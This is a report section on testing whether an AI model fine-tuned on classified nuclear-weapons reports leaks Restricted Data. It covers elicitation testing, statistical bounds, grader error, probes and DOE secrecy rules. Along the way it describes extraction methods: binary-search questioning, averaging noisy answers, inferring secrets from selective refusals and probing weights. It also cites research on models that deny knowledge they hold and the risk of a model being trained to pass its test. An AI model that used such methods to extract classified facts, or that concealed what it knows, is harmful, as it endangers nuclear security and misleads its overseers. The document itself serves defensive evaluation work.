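DOE and its laboratories have long had to review things that nobody can read like a report, such as computer programs. Los Alamos distributes some of its scientific software to outside users, including MCNP, which simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. A compiled program is a file of numbers, but a reviewer can read the source code it was compiled from.

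A model's training data resembles source code in this respect, which supports the training-source rule. But a compiler carries out the programmer's instructions exactly, whereas a model retains some reports far better than others. Removing a classified constant from source code is also much easier than removing a report from trained weights.

Weapon parts can also be classified even with no writing on them. If only a part's shape is secret, a plant can melt the part down and keep the valuable metal. Scrambling a model's weights, however, would destroy the model along with its secrets.

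Warhead inspections resemble output review more closely. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Detectors would measure the radiation from a closed container. Equipment called an *information barrier* would hide the detailed measurements and show only simple results, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The initiative ended in 2002, and the two countries never used its inspections.

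A laboratory could place a similar barrier around a model, so that users saw only "yes" or "no". The comparison fails because the inspectors could not choose what to measure. The governments had to agree in advance on every fact that the equipment would disclose, while a model's users can ask whatever they like. Suppose a classified dimension lies somewhere between 0 and 100 millimetres. A user could first ask whether it is more than 50, then keep halving the remaining range. After 20 answers the range would be

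100 mm ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0001 mm

so a barrier that limited only the form of the answers would give away the dimension. DOE would have to approve the questions as well, which would turn a general-purpose model into a device for a few fixed tasks.

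## Testing whether a model discloses classified information

Output review lets a laboratory use a classified model, but the weights stay on the classified network. Before DOE could let the weights leave that network, reviewers would need evidence about how the model responds to questions nobody has asked yet. The most direct way to get this evidence is an *elicitation test*, in which cleared experts question the model systematically and compare its answers with the classification guides.

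DOE already has a way to approve a new kind of review. Under Department of Energy Order 475.2B, as under Part 1045, a site manager can ask to meet a requirement by an alternative procedure, called an *equivalency*. The request must identify the requirement, explain why the site needs the change and describe the alternative. For a weapons laboratory, NNSA's classification officer decides after consulting the Director of the Office of Classification. An equivalency could let the laboratory satisfy the order by testing a model instead of reading line by line. The laboratory would need separate approval to depart from Part 1045, and its reviewers would still need a guide topic that gave a test result some legal effect.

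### Turning guide topics into questions

Suppose a guide topic classifies the alloy used in one component of a retired weapon as Secret/RD. A tester would first ask the model which alloy was used. She would then ask questions whose answers depend on the alloy, such as how to clean the component or what would corrode it, because good answers could reveal the alloy.

She must not name the alloy herself, because a model that tends to agree with its users would confirm it even if it had learned nothing from the reports.

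She also needs control questions about unclassified facts that appear in the training reports and are hard to find elsewhere. If the model cannot answer those either, its failure to answer questions about the alloy may only mean that it works badly or refuses most questions. Asking the public model that the laboratory started from the same questions would show what the classified training added.

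Some disclosures show up only when testers look at many answers together. Suppose they write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about classified facts, each with four options. A model that guessed would get about 250 right, and would reach 300 by luck less than once in a thousand tests. If the public model scores 250 and the fine-tuned model scores 300, the fine-tuned model has learned something from the classified reports, even though nobody can identify a particular answer that discloses it. The same can happen with numerical answers. If the classified length of a part is 40 mm and the model's answers to 50 repeats of the same question scatter evenly around 40, their average gives the correct length even though nearly all of them are wrong.

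Existing reviewers could do part of this work.

| Step | What existing reviewers can do | New skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the guide topics to test | Match the training files to the guides | None, if the laboratory kept a list of the files |
| Write the questions | Identify what the answer must not contain | Drawing out knowledge without supplying it |
| Run the model | Little | Fixing the version, the settings and the number of repeats |
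| Judge the answers | Compare each answer with the guide | Recognizing a disclosure spread over many answers |
| Decide what a clean result means | Little | Statistics |
| Sign the decision | One derivative classifier, or two reviewers if the file is already marked RD | Understanding what the test could have missed |

The laboratory could pair each reviewer with an engineer and a statistician. It could also use reviewers from other agencies, because the Code of Federal Regulations allows one agency's Restricted Data derivative classifiers to classify matter for another agency that accepts their authority. For example, a Defense Department reviewer could judge a model's answers about weapon deployments for a DOE laboratory.

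### What 10,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the testers ask n questions and find no RD in any answer. Let p be the disclosure rate, meaning the share of all questions of the same kind that would lead the model to disclose RD. If the testers chose their questions independently and at random, the chance of getting n clean answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would have been even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

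p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Clean answers | Upper bound on the disclosure rate | Disclosures still possible in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The upper bound is the highest disclosure rate reasonably consistent with the test, and the true rate could be zero. But a million queries is not many, since 500 analysts who each ask 20 questions a day would reach that total in 100 working days. If a model discloses RD at the upper-bound rate, anyone who asks it another 10,000 random questions has a 95% chance of obtaining RD at least once.

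The questions in a real test would seldom be independent. Testers might write 500 questions and reword each one 20 times to reach 10,000. If the model responds the same way to all 20 versions of each question, the testers have only 500 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. A laboratory that reported 10,000 answers with no disclosures, without mentioning the rewording, would overstate its evidence by a factor of 20.

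### Disclosures that the grader misses

The rule of three also assumes that the grader, whether a person or a program, notices every disclosure. If the grader notices only a fraction s of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If a grader that catches half of all disclosures finds none in 10,000 answers, the model could still disclose RD 600 times in a million queries.

That formula works only if the grader's misses are random. A program that compares answers with the text of the training reports might catch every quotation but miss every paraphrase. In that case, s would be zero for paraphrased secrets, and no number of clean answers would set a bound on them.

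The laboratory would also have to measure s, the grader's detection rate. Cleared staff could write 100 answers that contain RD and mix them with the others. If the grader caught 95, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 90%, which would raise the bound from 300 to about 333 per million. The combined confidence would be slightly below 95%, since both measurements could be wrong.

This check covers only the grading. To check the questions too, the laboratory could add invented facts to the training reports before training, such as the serial numbers of machines that never existed. Suppose a team that knows the invented facts can get the model to produce 80 of them, while the ordinary testers, who do not know them, find 60. The testers have missed at least 20 facts that the weights held, so they have probably missed some real ones too. The laboratory would have to label the invented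 facts clearly, or an analyst might later mistake them for real ones.

A test that finds secrets can also give some idea of how many remain. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 20 secrets, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's secrets, so its own 15 are probably about a quarter of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 secrets, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If both teams tend to find the same easy secrets, the true total is higher than 60.

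### A questioner with a purpose

A foreign intelligence service would choose its questions deliberately. Suppose a model discloses a secret in response to only one random question in a million. A test with 10,000 random questions has a 99% chance of missing it. But an engineer in another country's weapons programme already knows which gap in her design she needs to fill, and she would ask about that. Her first question could succeed, and DOE could not estimate her chances from the one-in-a-million rate.

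Testers can also think like an adversary and concentrate on the most valuable secrets. This is a better way to find disclosures, but the rule of three no longer applies because the questions are not a random sample. A laboratory should therefore run both kinds of test and report them separately. The random test estimates how often ordinary users would come across RD by accident, while the targeted test shows only what one group of experts managed to extract in the time it had.

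Testing time matters if the laboratory wants to release the file. Testers might have six weeks, while someone with a copy of the weights has no deadline and can alter the weights as well as query the model. A pass would show only how the model did on a particular test on a particular date, because researchers have recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, and there is no agreed standard for certifying that a model is free of classified information.

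### How many hours a test would take

The cost of testing depends mostly on the number of classification guide topics. The Department of Energy's 2022 review of its guides did not count topics on Restricted Data (RD), so any estimate of the number of topics for a weapons archive is a guess. If a model covers 1,000 topics and testers write ten questions on each, the test will have 10,000 questions.

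| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 questions | 5 minutes each | 833 |
| First review of the answers | 2 minutes each | 333 |
| Second review of the answers | 2 minutes each | 333 |
| Total | | About 1,500 |

One person could do this in about nine months. If the archive covered twelve subjects, reviewers would spend an average of 125 hours on each. Testers could reuse the questions when the laboratory retrained the model, so each new version would need only the 667 hours of reviewing. With four versions a year, the first year would take about 3,500 hours, or a little less than two full-time jobs. These figures are probably low, because difficult answers would take much longer than two minutes to review, particularly if a reviewer had to trace a claim to its source.

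A laboratory could do that much work, but it could not do enough to lower the bound to one disclosure in a million queries. Three million answers at two minutes each would take one reviewer 100,000 hours, or about 50 years. The National Research Council reported in 1995 that about 200 people in DOE had authority to declassify documents. Working full time, that many people would need three months to read the answers from a single checkpoint once.

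### Automated graders

An automated grader could screen three million answers and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. If it flagged 1% of the answers, reviewers would spend 1,000 hours reading 30,000 answers at two minutes each. The bound would then depend on how many disclosures the grader missed, and the published evidence on graders' miss rates comes from systems built for other purposes.

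The closest example in subject matter is a *classifier* (a program that sorts text into categories) that Anthropic developed with NNSA and DOE's laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. NNSA then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, and NNSA confirmed that the labels were right.

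Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gave an overall accuracy of 96.2% and described the test as preliminary.

The test was small, with just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier flagged no harmless prompts, so its published miss rate of 5.2% and overall error rate of 3.8% imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. It therefore missed about 11 of roughly 220 concerning prompts. By the rule of three, zero errors on the other 80 or so is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as almost 4%.

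After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations by mistake. A second program, which summarized flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but the company gave no detection rate for real traffic.

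This classifier looks for signs that a user may be trying to develop a weapon, so even a perfect version would not do a DOE reviewer's job. A historian could ask an innocent question and receive a stockpile figure that is still classified, and the classifier would correctly label the conversation harmless. NNSA also wrote its list at a classification level it could share with the company, so the list cannot have included the secrets a grader would need to recognize.

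The State Department has automated something closer to a reviewer's decision, though for diplomatic cables. The department had more cables approaching automatic declassification at 25 years than its staff could read. Its *AI Pilot Results* (2024) describes a three-month pilot that trained models on human decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997. The department then used the models on cables from 1998. By June 2024 the models had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%. Staff still checked samples, read cables the model was unsure about, and watched for topics that the training data did not cover.

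Eric Stein, a State Department official, said the model was 97% as accurate as people, Federal News Network reported. He attributed some of the remaining 3% to faulty data. The State Department measured accuracy against earlier human decisions, so if reviewers had repeatedly released something they should have withheld, the model would have learned to do the same and still scored well. The model cost about $400,000 to develop, which is cheap for a system that saves people from reading hundreds of thousands of documents.

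The State Department started with cables, which were relatively easy to review. The American Historical Association notes that they had always been electronic, so nobody had to scan them, and that years of earlier reviews provided training data. A DOE laboratory would have no comparable data until its reviewers had judged thousands of model answers. A single mistake about a weapon design could also be serious, whereas a few may be tolerable in 25-year-old cables.

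Results for assigning classification levels are weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained several models to predict the original level of documents that the government had since declassified. Their best model recognized just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. If a DOE grader had the same detection rate, 10,000 answers with no disclosures flagged would be consistent with up to nearly 430 disclosures per million queries, instead of 300. Gelbard and Hamilton warned in September 2025 that they had little training data and that people may have labelled some of it wrongly. They suggested letting future models consult the classification guides. For nuclear information, that would require a classified system.

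The Defense Department has sponsored similar research at the University of Maryland, and the department's records chief described that research to Federal News Network as a successful proof of concept. The department's newer pilot, ordered on 5 October 2026, is too recent to have results.

DOE's publicly described tools mostly help people find and track information. *Declassification Mission Application Server*, an entry in a federal data catalogue, lists systems for reviewing documents, distributing guides and recording who has authority to classify. Testers could use the records of who has that authority to assemble a panel. In its 2022 review, DOE reported that it had no electronic tool for marking documents according to its guides. Los Alamos has since built Terrier, which uses AI to make its classified weapons documents searchable (Bartman, 2026, *Fetching for knowledge*). A tester could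 use a similar tool to check whether a suspicious answer came from a particular report.

DOE and Lawrence Livermore also run a platform that measures how easily a model leaks information. Users upload a model, attack it and compare its score with other models' scores, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. DOE built the platform for utilities, equipment makers and others in the energy sector, and its scores do not show whether the leaked information is classified. But testing for classified information would require much of the same engineering, which Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, is already doing. DOE may have more specialised tools on its classified networks.

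### Looking inside the network

Questioning a model reveals only the information in its answers. As a network computes an answer, each layer also produces intermediate numbers, and researchers have found that these can contain information that never appears in the output. They usually look for it by training a small program, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a proposed answer is correct.

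In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare the factual knowledge encoded in three publicly available models with what the models expressed. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and ranked them twice, once by the probabilities the model gave them and once with a probe. They then measured how often correct answers ranked above incorrect ones. The probe's score was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

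An elicitation test would have recorded those cases as 1,000 answers that disclosed nothing. If the fact were the dimension of a warhead component, the weights would arguably still contain it, much as an encrypted report contains its text. Anyone who had the weights could also train a probe. They would need a list of candidate answers for it to rank, but such a list is easy to write for a dimension.

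In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The researchers tried to uncover the secrets by prompting the models and by examining their internals, and the most effective methods relied on the models' text. Examining a model's internals is therefore better as an addition to questioning than as a replacement for it.

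Probes would be more useful to DOE for classifying a file than for releasing one. If a probe identified the true value of a classified dimension far more often than chance on the fine-tuned model, but not on the public one, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had put the value into the weights. A failure would prove much less, since a better probe might succeed. A probe could also succeed because it had learned the facts from its own training, so the experimenters would have to test it on facts they had not used to train it. A probe trained on classified facts might itself need to be classified.

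A derivative classifier probably could not sign a decision based on a probe, because she can act only in subjects she knows and few weapon designers are experts in neural networks. She could refer the file to the Director of the Office of Classification, who could ask specialists to explain the evidence. If DOE wanted reviewers to rely on probes routinely, it would need a guide topic that specified the method and what score counted. Researchers would first have to show that the method worked on technical facts like those in weapons reports. They have mostly studied general knowledge, which is much more common in training data.

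### The secrecy of the test

The test questions can themselves be classified, even without their answers. "Which alloy does this component use?" may be harmless, but "Why did the designers replace the first alloy after the corrosion problem?" reveals both the problem and the replacement. A complete set of questions would be more sensitive, because it would list what DOE wants to hide. The laboratory would have to keep the set on a classified network and away from the team that trains the model, who might otherwise train it to pass the test.

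Test scores could also be sensitive. Reporting even a low failure rate, such as 3 topics out of 1,000, would show outsiders who already have the model that it is worth searching. Naming the topics would also show them where to look.

The "no comment" rule in the Code of Federal Regulations makes such results even harder to share, because it bars people with access to RD from confirming suspected RD in the open literature. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), which the department still lists as current in *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program*, gives detailed instructions. The policy defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Employees who intentionally confirm such information to an uncleared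 person risk penalties ranging from a reprimand to prosecution.

Under these instructions, reading a book that contains RD does not count as a comment, and neither does collecting publications on a subject such as uranium centrifuges. But an employee may not collect only the publications that contain classified information, because the selection would show which publications contain it. A list of a public model's classified answers would break the rule for the same reason if an uncleared person saw it.

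Suppose DOE tested a model that anyone can download, and a cleared tester recognized a classified dimension in one of its answers. She could not tell the model's developer that the dimension was correct. She also could not point out only the wrong answers, because her silence about the others would suggest they were correct. The instructions allow DOE to give the result of a classification review only to the person who submitted the document. By analogy, a developer who submitted a model might learn whether it had passed, but could not publish the result. DOE can make exceptions for safety, public health and similar concerns through separate procedures.

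A model trained to refuse questions could still reveal classified information through its refusals. DOE warns employees that using "no comment" selectively can itself confirm a secret. If someone answers ten questions about weapons and declines the eleventh, the listener can infer that the eleventh answer is sensitive. DOE therefore advises employees to decline the whole type of question, such as every question about yields. If a model refused only when the true answer was classified, a patient user could work out from its refusals what the classification guides protect. Refusing whole subjects would reveal less but would also make the model less useful to the materials team.

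Outsiders therefore could not check DOE's verdict on a model, because they could not see the questions, repeat the grading or learn why a model had failed. If DOE released a model's weights after it passed the test, and a newspaper then claimed to have obtained a bomb component's dimensions from the model, DOE could not defend the test by saying that the dimensions were wrong.

NNSA and Anthropic have cooperated within these limits. NNSA judged whether prompts were harmful or benign without having to confirm any technical fact, and Anthropic used artificial prompts to avoid sharing its users' conversations. But outsiders still have to trust that NNSA's list contains the right signs. Industry is also cautious about publishing such work. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material on the subject only after experts have reviewed it.

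DOE could publish more about its testing method than its results. It could describe how testers choose topics, how many independent questions they ask and how often their grader misses a known disclosure. It could also train a second model on invented reports about a fictional machine and let universities run the whole procedure on it. Outside researchers could then reveal a weakness in the test, without needing a clearance, by finding facts in that model that DOE's testers had missed.
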